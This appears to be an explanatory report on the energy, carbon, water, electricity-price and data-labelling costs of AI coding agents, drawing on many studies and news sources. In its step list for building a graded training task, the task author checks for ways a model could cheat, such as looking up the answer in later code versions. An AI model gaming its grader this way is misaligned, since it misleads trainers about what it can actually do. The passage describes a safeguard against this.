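*Towards Green AI* (2026) found that three small code models, each with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used noticeably more energy for each token they generated when the input was 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long. An agent's context is often 20 times longer than that.

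Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy used in their engineer's ten weeks of AI-assisted coding, including the energy of consulting the context. A typical request in the engineer's log contained 804 new tokens, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. The model consults about 154,000 tokens to produce each output token, which adds up to about 60 million reads from memory per request. They compared several ways of accounting for these reads. The last row of the table applies Couch's energy figures to the same token counts.

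| Method | Typical request (Wh) | Ten weeks (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits, an existing estimator based on output tokens | 0.7 | 10 |
| New model, with cached tokens free | 0.7 | 37 |
| New model, with cached tokens consulted but not reprocessed | 11.5 | 248 |
| New model, with cached tokens processed afresh each time | 30.1 | 456 |
| Couch's energy per token | 7.1 | 67 |

Estimates range from 0.19 kWh per working day with EcoLogits to 4.9 kWh in the main estimate. EcoLogits is almost certainly too low for agents, because its figure for the chips' energy doesn't depend on the input. The main estimate's total of 248 kWh is probably too high. About 90% of the chips' and servers' share comes from consulting the context, and Vartziotis and colleagues calibrated that part of the model on requests of about 500 tokens in and 500 out. They confirmed on three open models that the time needed to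 write a token grows almost in step with the context, but this doesn't establish how much energy is used. They place their own figures "at or towards the high end of the plausible range". Uncertainty about the size of Anthropic's models alone gives a range of 105 to 585 kWh for the total.

Couch's method gives an estimate between these extremes, but its treatment of cached tokens is fragile because it infers their energy use from their price. Cached tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 cost a fortieth of the input price instead of a tenth, which would cut his estimate for the ten weeks from 67 kWh to about 40 kWh. Better engineering might explain part of the price cut and competition the rest, but an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

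Hausfather's range doesn't include every estimate either. Vartziotis and colleagues' main estimate is about 250 Wh per million tokens. At that rate, Hausfather's eight weeks would have taken about 800 kWh, more than double the top of the range.

Users can reduce the energy used for re-reading, whatever its true size. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a fresh session for every task would have cut the total by up to 61%. The real saving would be smaller, since an agent with an empty context has to find some of the same information again. They also estimate that Opus, the largest Anthropic model in the log, needed about ten times as much energy as Haiku, the smallest, for the same tokens. Using Opus for a simple search through a project's files therefore wastes energy.

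### What researchers have measured

Researchers can measure the energy use of open models directly because anyone can download and run them. The absolute numbers don't transfer well to commercial tools. The open models in these experiments are much smaller than Claude or GPT, which lowers their energy use, but a company's servers handle many users' requests together, which saves energy that a single machine wastes. Oviedo and colleagues found that prominent figures based on unrealistic operating conditions overstated energy use by 4 to 20 times. Comparisons between set-ups on the same machine are more useful.

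*AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model with 30 billion parameters, running on a laptop, on 500 real software problems from GitHub. The model solved 94 of them and used an average of 2.7 Wh per problem. Successful attempts averaged 1.5 Wh and failed ones 3.0 Wh, because failed attempts tended to run longer. Failures therefore used about 90% of the electricity, and the total came to about 14 Wh per solved problem. The strongest commercial models now solve most problems of this kind, so failures should account for a smaller share of their electricity use.

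Pham and colleagues then trained a small program to predict failure from the model's confidence in the words it chose. Stopping likely failures at the fifth step cut wasted energy by 18 to 19% and lost fewer than 5% of the solved problems.

Panigrahy and colleagues reached a similar result with 11,621 tasks and eight models. Each failed attempt used about as much energy as a complete one. In one logic problem, the agent failed twice before answering and used about 160 joules each time, so counting only the final attempt would have missed two-thirds of the energy. They recommend dividing all the energy, including failures, by the number of correct results. On that measure, the agent used more energy than a single request to the model in 41 of 45 comparisons, all on tasks the model could often answer by itself. It used less in the other four, where it could pass a calculation to a calculator.

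Adding more agents increases electricity use further. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on five kinds of software work.

| Set-up | Energy relative to a single query | Short programming exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single query, no agent | 1.00 | 96.8% |
| One agent | 1.20 | 94.2% |
| Two agents | 3.06 | Between 94.2% and 96.8% |
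| Four agents | 6.36 | Between 94.2% and 96.8% |

Four agents did best only at finding security flaws, scoring 55.4% against 49.7% for a single query, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. The programming exercises took about 1 Wh each on the largest server, averaged over the models and set-ups. The experiment shows how much energy it takes to have agents check each other's work. It doesn't show how much goes into re-reading a long session, because the exercises were short and the context could hold only 4,096 tokens.

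### A day in dollars, carbon and water

Electricity is a very small part of what users pay for tokens. At 16.8 cents per kWh, the household price in Bahi's calculator, the electricity for Couch's median day costs 22 cents, or 1.2% of the token price of about $17.50. Large industrial customers usually pay less than households, and at an assumed 9 cents per kWh the day's electricity costs 12 cents, or 0.7%. The share stays under 1% at any electricity price below about 13.5 cents per kWh.

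The highest main estimate doesn't change the conclusion much. At the prices that Couch lists for Sonnet 4.5, the tokens in Vartziotis and colleagues' ten-week log would have cost about $518. The 248 kWh of electricity for those tokens would cost $22 at 9 cents per kWh, or about 4% of the token price. Most of the rest covers costs such as chips, buildings and staff, as well as profit, so a user can't judge the energy use from the bill.

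The CO₂ emissions depend on where the electricity comes from. Hunner gets about 715 grams for Couch's day by assuming that data centres use electricity 48% more carbon-intensive than the American average. Hausfather used the American average of 341 grams per kWh, which would give about 440 grams for the same day and about 1 kg for Hausfather's own. Vartziotis and colleagues list 35 grams per kWh for Sweden and 589 for Poland, so Couch's day would emit about 46 grams in Sweden and 766 in Poland. Manufacturing the hardware adds less than 2% to Vartziotis and colleagues' carbon total.

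All of these figures are averages for a whole grid. The emissions from an additional load depend on which power stations respond to it, so a user would need to know the data centre's location and the time of day to work them out. Anthropic doesn't disclose where it serves a given request. Even at Hunner's higher figure, and assuming $200 of climate damage per tonne, the external cost of Couch's day is about 14 cents.

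Hunner estimates that the same day of coding uses 6.5 litres of water, about 0.4% of the average American's daily water footprint of 1,600 litres. This estimate seems slightly low, because scaling up Hunner's own figure of 2 ml per chat query to 1.3 kWh gives nearly 9 litres. Power stations use most of this water. As Hunner points out, the comparison with a national average is a poor guide to the effect on a town where water is scarce.

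### The training energy that the estimates leave out

Couch, Bahi, and Vartziotis and colleagues all leave out the energy used for training, including pre-training, post-training, and the experiments and abandoned attempts behind a finished model, and none of them estimates how much that is. Vartziotis and colleagues also omit idle machines, which made up 10% of Google's figure for a chat prompt, and the energy needed to store cached text between requests.

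Couch's check against Anthropic's data centres gives a rough idea of how much electricity the 1.3 kWh estimate could be missing. The company had more than 1 GW of capacity, and You estimated that running its models (inference) took more than 80 MW. If inference took only about 85 MW of a 1 GW total and the rest went into developing new models, dividing the total among customers' use would multiply Couch's figure by about 12, to about 15 kWh a day. This is an extreme case, since inference may well have taken much more than 85 MW and companies don't run their full capacity all the time. At 9 cents per kWh, 15 kWh would cost about $1.40, or 8% of the token price.

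Training energy counts towards the average cost of a coding session but hardly at all towards its marginal cost.

### Whether an agent uses less energy than a person

Altman has defended AI's energy use by arguing that people also take a lot of energy to train. A 2024 academic study by Ren and colleagues makes a more careful comparison. According to Hartmann's *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), it compared the energy, water and carbon that a mid-sized model needs to write a 500-word text with a share of a human writer's entire footprint. Other researchers have cited the result as evidence that a model uses far fewer resources than equivalent human work.

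Ren and colleagues admit that their treatment of the human footprint "may seem unconventional" and that larger models "may be more energy-consuming than human labor". Both concessions weaken the study as evidence about coding agents. Their model also didn't write out long chains of reasoning, and writing one short text involves none of the repeated reading and failed attempts of an agent's session.

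The same accounting can still favour an agent. Hunner gives American electricity generation, which supplies factories and offices as well as homes, as 12,712 kWh per person per year, or about 1.45 kWh for each hour of the year. On this basis, Couch's agents use less electricity than is assigned to the time they save if they save him more than about 54 minutes of work a day. Hausfather's agents would have to save about two hours a day, and those of the engineer described by Vartziotis and colleagues more than three.

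This has the same problem as Altman's comparison, because a person still uses electricity during the hour they save. The saving might be only the energy they would have used specifically for that work. Hausfather estimates that a laptop draws about 50 W, so switching it off for an hour saves 0.05 kWh. At that rate, offsetting 1.3 kWh would take 26 hours of saved laptop time a day.

A tool could save more by making a journey unnecessary. Hunner lists about 1,500 grams of greenhouse gases for driving five miles in a petrol car, roughly twice the emissions of a day with Couch's agents. A developer who finished the week's work early and skipped one commute could offset the emissions from several days of agent use. But a firm that keeps the same staff and office hours, and uses the agents to produce more software, saves none of the energy its staff use, so the whole 1.3 kWh is additional.

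## What share of electricity goes to AI and how much of that to coding

A developer's day with coding agents uses perhaps 2 kWh, which is negligible for a power company, but millions of such days add up to a load that requires new power stations and lines. Nobody reports the size of that load, so any estimate has to start from the figures for data centres as a whole.

### All data centres, AI centres and coding

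The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes some of the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity use. Its *Energy demand from AI*, part of an April 2025 report, puts that use at about 415 TWh in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Data centres' use grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA's April 2026 update gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects about 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world demand. Data centres accounted for 70 TWh of the 2025 rise in world demand, which the IEA puts at about 800 TWh.

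Those totals cover everything that runs in a data centre, including streaming, online banking and company email. Centres built mainly for AI are growing much faster. Their use rose by about 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the agency, gives 40% growth for conventional centres over the same five years. These rates are enough to work out roughly how much the AI centres use now. If they used *A* TWh in 2025 and conventional centres used *C*:

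**A + C = 485 and 3A + 1.4C = 950, which gives A ≈ 170 TWh**

| | 2025 | Growth in 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 17% | 950 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres | about 170 TWh (derived) | 50% | about 510 TWh (derived) |
| Coding tools | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The 170 TWh figure could be off by 20 or 30 TWh in either direction because the IEA rounds its growth rates. It also excludes AI that runs in ordinary data centres.

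Forecasters disagree about how much electricity data centres use now, and disagree more about later years. Bahi cites the research firm Gartner, which estimates 447 TWh for 2025 and forecasts 565 TWh for 2026 and more than 1,200 TWh by 2030. Gartner attributes 31% of the 2026 total, about 175 TWh, to servers designed for AI. The IEA's 2025 scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 TWh, if people adopt AI slowly and shortages delay construction, to more than 1,700 TWh.

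### Why a small world share can be a large local one

The United States has the largest data-centre load of any country. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) use server and chip shipments, the power each machine draws and the energy for cooling to estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They estimate 22% growth in 2025, which would bring the total to about 234 TWh. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, put total American demand in 2025 at 4,051 TWh, so data centres' share was probably just under 6%. Smith and colleagues expect the share to reach 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

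Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA. In *Artificial intelligence*, the IEA projects that they will account for almost half of the growth to 2030. Smith and colleagues project only a third for 2024 to 2030, although they expect data centres to add about 457 TWh, nearly twice the 240 TWh in the IEA's 2025 projection. Their share is lower because they use a forecast from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, which implies that all other uses will grow by 24% in six years. That would be a sharp change from 2005 to 2025, when total American demand grew by only about 0.5% a year.

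A data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts at one point on the grid, whereas electric cars and air conditioners spread their demand over a whole country. Data centres also tend to cluster. They use over 20% of Virginia's electricity (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*). E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* lists seven more states that could pass 20% by the end of the decade: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. Kauf counts 21 large AI centres under construction in the US, all but two of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

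A data centre's location can affect the grid more than its size. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models adding 5 GW of data centres at different places on the Texas grid without building new lines or power stations. With the data centres near Houston, the grid failed to supply about 35 GWh over a summer season. With them near the small town of Childress, the shortfall was 18,700 GWh, because the existing lines couldn't carry enough power there.

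### Estimating coding's share

A rough estimate multiplies the number of developers by the electricity for a day's coding and the number of working days:

**30 million developers × 2.15 kWh × 230 days ≈ 15 TWh a year**

That is about 3% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025, 9% of the amount derived above for AI centres, and 0.05% of the world's electricity. Bahi's reference value of 2.15 kWh for a developer's day with coding agents comes from the logs of two heavy users. The figure of 30 million developers is an assumption, and any count would depend on whether it included students, hobbyists and people who write a little code as part of another job.

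| What changes | Result | Share of data centres' 2025 use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.8 TWh | 3.1% |
| 10 million developers | 4.9 TWh | 1.0% |
| 50 million developers | 24.7 TWh | 5.1% |
| 1.2 kWh a day | 8.3 TWh | 1.7% |
| 5.9 kWh a day | 40.7 TWh | 8.4% |
| 200 days | 12.9 TWh | 2.7% |
| 260 days | 16.8 TWh | 3.5% |
| All three low | 2.4 TWh | 0.5% |
| All three high | 76.7 TWh | 15.8% |

The estimate depends mostly on the energy used per day and hardly at all on the number of working days. The figure of 2.15 kWh a day is almost certainly too high for the average programmer. If a quarter of the 30 million programmers used 2.15 kWh a day and the rest used 0.1 kWh, the total would be 4.2 TWh, or 0.9%.

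Spending provides another check. Couch's agents used about 75 Wh per dollar of tokens, so 15 TWh would correspond to nearly $200 billion of tokens a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year from all uses of its models, including coding, or about 5 TWh at the same rate. To reach 15 TWh, the world's programmers would have to buy about three times as much as Anthropic sells to all its customers. That seems too much, although revenue understates use. Subscribers can get far more tokens for their money than the list price implies, and a dollar now buys more cached tokens because Anthropic has cut their price on its newest models. A share between 1% and 3% fits these checks better than a higher one.

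Programming's share of AI tokens is a poor estimate of its share of AI electricity, because most of a coding agent's tokens are cached and take less energy to process. Couch's median session used about 69 Wh per million tokens, while a 600-token chat answer that uses 0.3 Wh works out to 500 Wh per million. At these rates, if programming and chat each accounted for half of all tokens, programming would use about 12% of the energy.

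The formula also omits training. Smith and colleagues assume, from an analyst firm's data, that training used about 35% of the power of American AI servers in 2024 and will use roughly 20% in 2030. Adding coding's proportional share of training would raise the 15 TWh estimate to about 23 TWh at 35%, or 18 to 19 TWh at 20%. This correction is much smaller than the twelvefold maximum for one developer's daily use, which was based on Anthropic's total capacity. But the 35% is an average across many kinds of AI, and a company competing to build new coding models may well use a larger share of its power for training.

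At the average American emission rate of 341 grams per kWh, 15 TWh would produce about 5 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. If a tonne does $200 of damage, that is about $1 billion a year, or $34 per developer. For comparison, the IEA expects emissions from all data centres to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

### Cheaper tasks and rising demand

According to the IEA, improvements in software and chips have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. The agency calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year. Yet electricity use by AI data centres rose by half in 2025. If each task needs a tenth of the energy and total use grows by half, the amount of work has grown fifteenfold.

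Economists call this kind of response the rebound effect: greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it, which offsets some or all of the saving and can even raise total consumption. When long agent sessions were slow and expensive, for example, programmers asked for a few lines of code at a time. At lower prices, they can let an agent reread a whole project, run the tests and try again. The IEA estimates that such agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

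Only the extra use caused by lower costs counts as rebound, however. The models also became more capable, and the IEA reports that the main providers tripled their active users in a year. Some of those people would have started using the models even at the old prices, and no published figure separates them from those drawn by lower prices. Efficiency gains can also offset growth in demand. According to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, data centres' share of American electricity stayed below 2% until 2015 despite the growth of the internet, because computing and cooling became more efficient. But Smith and colleagues expect growth in computing to exceed the gains from better chips this decade.

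Higher total electricity use isn't a loss if the extra tasks are worth their full cost, but flat monthly subscriptions encourage some tasks that aren't.

The number of developers is a weaker guide to electricity demand when agents run unattended, because one person can leave several running overnight and is no longer limited by how many prompts they can type. Hausfather's heaviest day took about 11 kWh. If 5% of the 30 million developers used that much every day of the year, they would use 6 TWh, about 40% of the main estimate for everyone.

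People who aren't developers can also use agents. Bahi gives the example of a billion people who each delegate ten tasks a day to an agent and ask for twenty short chat answers. This would use 63 GW on average, or about 550 TWh a year, nearly as much as Gartner's total for all data centres in 2026. The example is not a forecast, and it assumes that efficiency stays the same.

Token prices and hardware shortages limit this growth. At Couch's rate, 11 kWh corresponds to about $147 of tokens, more than a quarter of the daily pay of a developer on $125,000 a year, so an employer who pays by the token would notice. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027, alongside queues for gas turbines and grid connections. While chips are scarce, more AI coding may partly displace other AI work, adding less to total electricity use than the growth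 in tokens suggests. Multiplying tokens sold by energy per token will become a better way to estimate coding's electricity use than counting developers.

### Whether data centres raise household bills

American household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly tracking it from 2019 to 2024, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Many voters who rejected data centres in November 2026 were worried about their bills. Rivera Rivota and colleagues, whose work had support from Google's charitable arm, point to several causes besides data centres, including storm repairs, wildfire protection, ageing lines and the price of gas. In California, which had the largest increase of any state, wildfire costs alone add about 4 cents per kWh.

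Extra demand can raise or lower electricity prices. Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year at 15 cents per kWh, which just covers its costs of $1.5 billion. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh.

- If existing lines and power stations have room, serving the new customer might cost $200 million a year. The average cost falls to 14.2 cents, because more kilowatt-hours share the fixed costs.
- If the utility has to build a lot of new equipment, the cost might be $400 million, and the average rises to 15.8 cents.
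- If serving the data centre costs $200 million but it has negotiated a price of 8 cents, it pays only $160 million. Everyone else then pays 15.4 cents, even though the average cost has fallen.

Utilities and many economists emphasise the first outcome. Martin and Peskoe argue in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill* that the third is common, because utilities offer special rates to attract technology companies and use their monopolies to shift the cost of the discounts to the public.

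Watten, Bistline and Blanford provide the strongest statistical evidence that households have benefited. Comparing states directly would be misleading, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers needed a factor that attracts data centres but doesn't otherwise affect today's electricity prices, so they used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables, which data centres need, usually follow those highways. Using only the differences in data-centre growth that the highway plan predicts, and controlling for population and the size of the economy, they found that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024 (95% confidence interval: 1.4% to 12.1% lower).

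The method assumes that the highway plan affects electricity prices only through data centres and the factors the researchers control for. That may not hold, because highways also influenced where factories and suburbs grew. The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of data-centre growth in the main estimate, and a simpler comparison of changes within each state puts the effect on prices close to zero. Watten and colleagues calculate that data-centre growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rates by 6%, but their estimate from those years alone implies a cut of less than 3%. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, which Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates* describes as a research group owned by utilities, and utilities profit from selling more power. The evidence against a large increase in average prices before 2025 is stronger than the evidence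 for a fall.

Other researchers have found small price increases or no clear effect. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, who studied 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimated that, compared with what prices would otherwise have been, the data centres added from 2020 to 2025 raised household prices by 0.17 cents per kWh, or $1.70 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. That was about 4% of the total price rise over the period. Industrial customers paid 0.54 cents more per kWh. The increases came with data centres that rent space to other companies, and the researchers found no discernible rise from those of the big technology companies.

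A team at Rutgers (2026) compared household bills in 22,834 postal areas across 24 states and found no robust effect when a data centre opened nearby. This comparison could easily miss an increase, because a utility usually charges the same rates across a wide area, so any increase would also reach homes in postal areas without a data centre.

All these studies cover years when many grids still had spare capacity, which can let prices fall as demand grows. Prices fell in North Dakota as large new customers arrived because the state had plenty of gas, coal and cheap wind power to sell them, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don't do — to electricity prices*. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Virginia, was already congested. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growing demand tended to go with lower rates, but PJM was the exception, according to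 E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026). PJM's capacity prices, which are paid to power stations for being available when demand peaks, rose by a record amount for 2025/26, and Zhou and colleagues identify data centres as the main cause.

To estimate the effect of a much larger expansion, Zhou and colleagues added all 371 announced projects, totalling 38.9 GW, to the Texas model, which selected the cheapest power stations and lines to build. Household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh in the summer half of the year, almost ten times the increase that Rana and colleagues measured. About two-thirds came from higher wholesale prices, and the rest from charges for new transmission lines. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather they used, and fell to 0.92 cents when developers could build gas plants beside the data centres. Companies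 won't complete every announced project, but the effect doesn't shrink in proportion. With a quarter of the announced load, the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it.

If coding uses 3% of data-centre electricity, its share of the $1.70 a month is about 5 cents per household. Counting it as 9% of AI centres' use, which makes more sense for the newest buildings, gives about 15 cents. In the Texas case, where a home using 1,000 kWh would pay $16.40 more in a summer month, the same shares come to about 50 cents and $1.50. These sums are small for most families, but they fall on people who may never use a coding tool, and CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that poorer rural households bear a disproportionate part of such costs. Part of what households lose is a transfer to the owners of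 existing power stations, who receive more for the same electricity when wholesale prices rise, and that part doesn't belong in E.

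## What human data labelling costs and who bears it

AI companies publish even less about data labelling than about their electricity use. Outsiders rely on leaked financial documents, job advertisements and interviews with people who do the work or sell it. From this evidence, they estimate that the industry spends billions of dollars a year on labelling, a small fraction of what it spends on compute.

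### What labellers do for a coding model

Programmers supply the example solutions and the comparisons of answers that post-training needs. Where no program can grade an answer, they also write a rubric, a list of criteria a good answer must meet. Briefly's *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* gives the example of a software engineer who checks a model's code for security flaws or missing functions, then writes a rubric for grading later attempts. Other engineers write automatic tests and build training environments.

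AI companies buy much of this labour from intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit contractors and check their work. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, dates the rush for programmers to early 2024, when Scale AI asked Mercor, then a small staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also building its own labelling team, partly to avoid paying the intermediaries' margins.

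### One coding task, from its author to the model's reward

A graded task has three parts: an instruction, a copy of the software to work on, and a grader that scores the result. Niederman, Yang and Erdil, in *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, mention a very simple case, raising the maximum length of a password from 8 characters to 16. All three work at Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks for AI companies. A task like theirs would go through these steps:

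1. The author freezes a copy of the program at one point in its history and writes the instruction.
2. The author writes the tests. A 12-character password has to work, a 17-character one has to fail, and everything that worked before has to keep working.
3. The author solves the task and runs the tests before and after the change. At least one test must fail before it, and all of them must pass after it.
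4. The author looks for ways to cheat. If the copy includes later versions of the program, for example, the model can look up the answer there.
5. The AI company's model tries the task many times, and the grader gives each attempt a 1 or a 0.
6. The training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts.

The last step depends on comparing attempts. Suppose 8 out of 64 succeed, so the average score is 0.125. In a simplified version of the usual method, each attempt's reward is its score minus the average, which gives 0.875 for a success and −0.125 for a failure. If all 64 succeed or all fail, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI, report that buyers therefore want tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. One interviewee suggested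 dropping a task once the model solves it in about 70% of attempts.

The password task would be too easy for current models. Niederman and colleagues explain that builders could once take such tasks and their tests from public code, but that models now need problems with some of the requirements left unstated. For example, a user might paste a whole document into the password box and freeze the page. The task's author has to think of this possibility to test whether the model prevents it, so the work now calls for experienced engineers.

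Barber and Denain put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, though rare software tasks reach $20,000. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Buying that many at the usual prices would cost between about $5 million and $49 million.

The compute for practising on a task can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that each attempt would soon use 500,000 tokens, which they valued at $15 per million, the price of a leading model at the time:

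**500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480**

If the AI company reuses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues concluded that skimping on tasks wastes compute, and predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each one. The prediction suited their business, Mechanize, which sells carefully built tasks. Some months later, Barber and Denain found mostly lower prices. The $2,400 probably overstates the resources used, because a token's price includes the seller's profit.

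### What the AI companies spend

The available figures measure different things. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor's gross revenue, which includes the money it passed on to contractors, was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and that 91% of it came from makers of AI models. Other figures are annualised, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, quotes Bloomberg's revenue figure for Scale AI. Contrary Research gives one for Surge AI, which discloses little itself. ForkLog's *Office AI* repeats The Information's 2025 report of OpenAI's budget, and Barber and Denain cite The Information's figure for Anthropic.

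| Company | Amount | What it measures | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | Gross revenue, first half of 2026 | The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion | Annualised gross revenue, October 2026 | Sacra (estimate) |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | Annualised gross revenue from AI training, 2026 | The Information |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Revenue, 2024 | Contrary Research |
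| Scale AI | $870 million | Revenue, 2024 | Bloomberg |
| OpenAI | About $1 billion | Planned spending on experts and environments, 2025 | The Information |
| OpenAI | $8 billion | The same, 2030 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Over $1 billion | Spending on environments under discussion in September 2025, for the following year | The Information |

The rows can't be added into a total, because the budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic become the revenue of firms like Mercor and would be counted twice. Sources also disagree about individual firms. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, over 60% more than Bloomberg's figure. None of these amounts is for coding alone.

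Estimates for the whole industry are even rougher. *Feeding the machine*, citing investors and insiders, puts spending in 2025 at over $10 billion, most of it by about five AI companies. That looks high, because it implies an average of around $2 billion each, while OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion and Kourabi and Patel think it spends more than most of its rivals. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, another supplier, probably took in about $4 billion between them in 2025. The $10 billion could be right if it includes the companies' own labelling staff.

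*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Mercor documents, reports that the company pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million of the $614 million for the first half of 2026. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. At that margin, no more than $44 of every $100 that an AI company pays Mercor would reach the people doing the work, compared with about $67 now. This could happen without a cut in contractors' hourly pay, because Mercor also plans to sell more software, which takes less labour per dollar of sales.

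### Whether labelling costs more than compute

Zhu and Kang estimated in 2025 that in 2024 the industry spent 3.1 times as much on data labelling as on compute for training leading models. If that ratio described total spending, labelling would be the main cost of making a coding model.

Zhu and Kang added up the revenue of the major labelling firms and compared it with the cost of compute for six models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The labelling total covers all kinds of work for all customers, including labels for experiments and unreleased models, while the compute total covers only the final training run of each model. They state that they left out earlier research and the cost of building data centres, so their ratio can't show how a company divides its budget.

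At OpenAI, by contrast, labelling cost about a tenth as much as research compute in 2025, if the company spent the $1 billion it had planned for experts and environments that year. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's compute for research and development at about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The gap between labelling and compute spending may widen, since Anthropic alone has made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

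Zhu and Kang also calculate that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs rose by only 1.3 times. If the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI in the table had grown 88-fold, the two firms together would have taken in about $24 million in 2023, which is hard to believe. Zhu and Kang attribute most of the growth to Mercor, but Sacra puts Mercor's annualised revenue at only $34.6 million at the end of 2024. The 88-fold figure may be an average of the firms' separate growth rates, which one tiny, fast-growing firm can push up sharply.

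Their argument works better for small projects that start from a finished model. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, needed only $360 of compute for its extra training. Zhu and Kang estimate that producing its 600 training examples by hand would cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much. The $360 covers only the last and cheapest part of the compute, because someone else had already paid for the original model.

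### The cost for each user

A company pays for labelling once per model, so the cost per user falls as use grows. Contrary Research reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The $1 billion OpenAI planned to spend on labelling comes to $1.25 per weekly user.

No one has published coding's share of labelling budgets, so the table shows three possible yearly costs, each divided among different numbers of developers.

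| Yearly labelling bill for coding | 1 million developers | 10 million developers | 30 million developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1,000 | $100 | $33 |
| $3 billion | $3,000 | $300 | $100 |
| $10 billion | $10,000 | $1,000 | $333 |

The bottom row assigns the industry's entire estimated spending on labelling to coding, which is certainly too much. Even so, with 30 million users, the cost per user is less than 0.3% of a developer's $125,000 salary. With a million users it would be 8%, so labelling could be a serious cost for a company with few customers.

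The cost per user falls only if the number of users grows faster than the budget. If OpenAI's spending on experts and environments reached $8 billion in 2030, the company would need 6.4 billion weekly users to keep the cost at $1.25 per user. Kourabi and Patel report that AI companies reuse some purchases for later models, such as working copies of websites, which cost about $20,000 each. Individual tasks stop being useful sooner because models learn to solve them.

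### What tests and synthetic data can replace

Code needs less human judgement than work in most fields because a computer can run it and check the result. A computer can't check a legal brief or an advertisement this way, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics for grading them. People who do this work told The Verge that one rubric often takes 10 hours or more. At $95 an hour, the average that Mercor reports for its contractors, a 10-hour rubric costs $950.

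Software can turn public records of code changes into tasks with almost no new labour. Kourabi and Patel describe how the SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 pull requests on GitHub. It kept only changes that came with tests, used a language model to work out how to install each program, and ran the tests before and after the change. This left 21,336 usable tasks, about 5% of the original pull requests. SWE-smith creates more tasks by inserting bugs into working programs and keeping those that make a test fail. Both methods depend on work that programmers had already done without payment from the AI companies.

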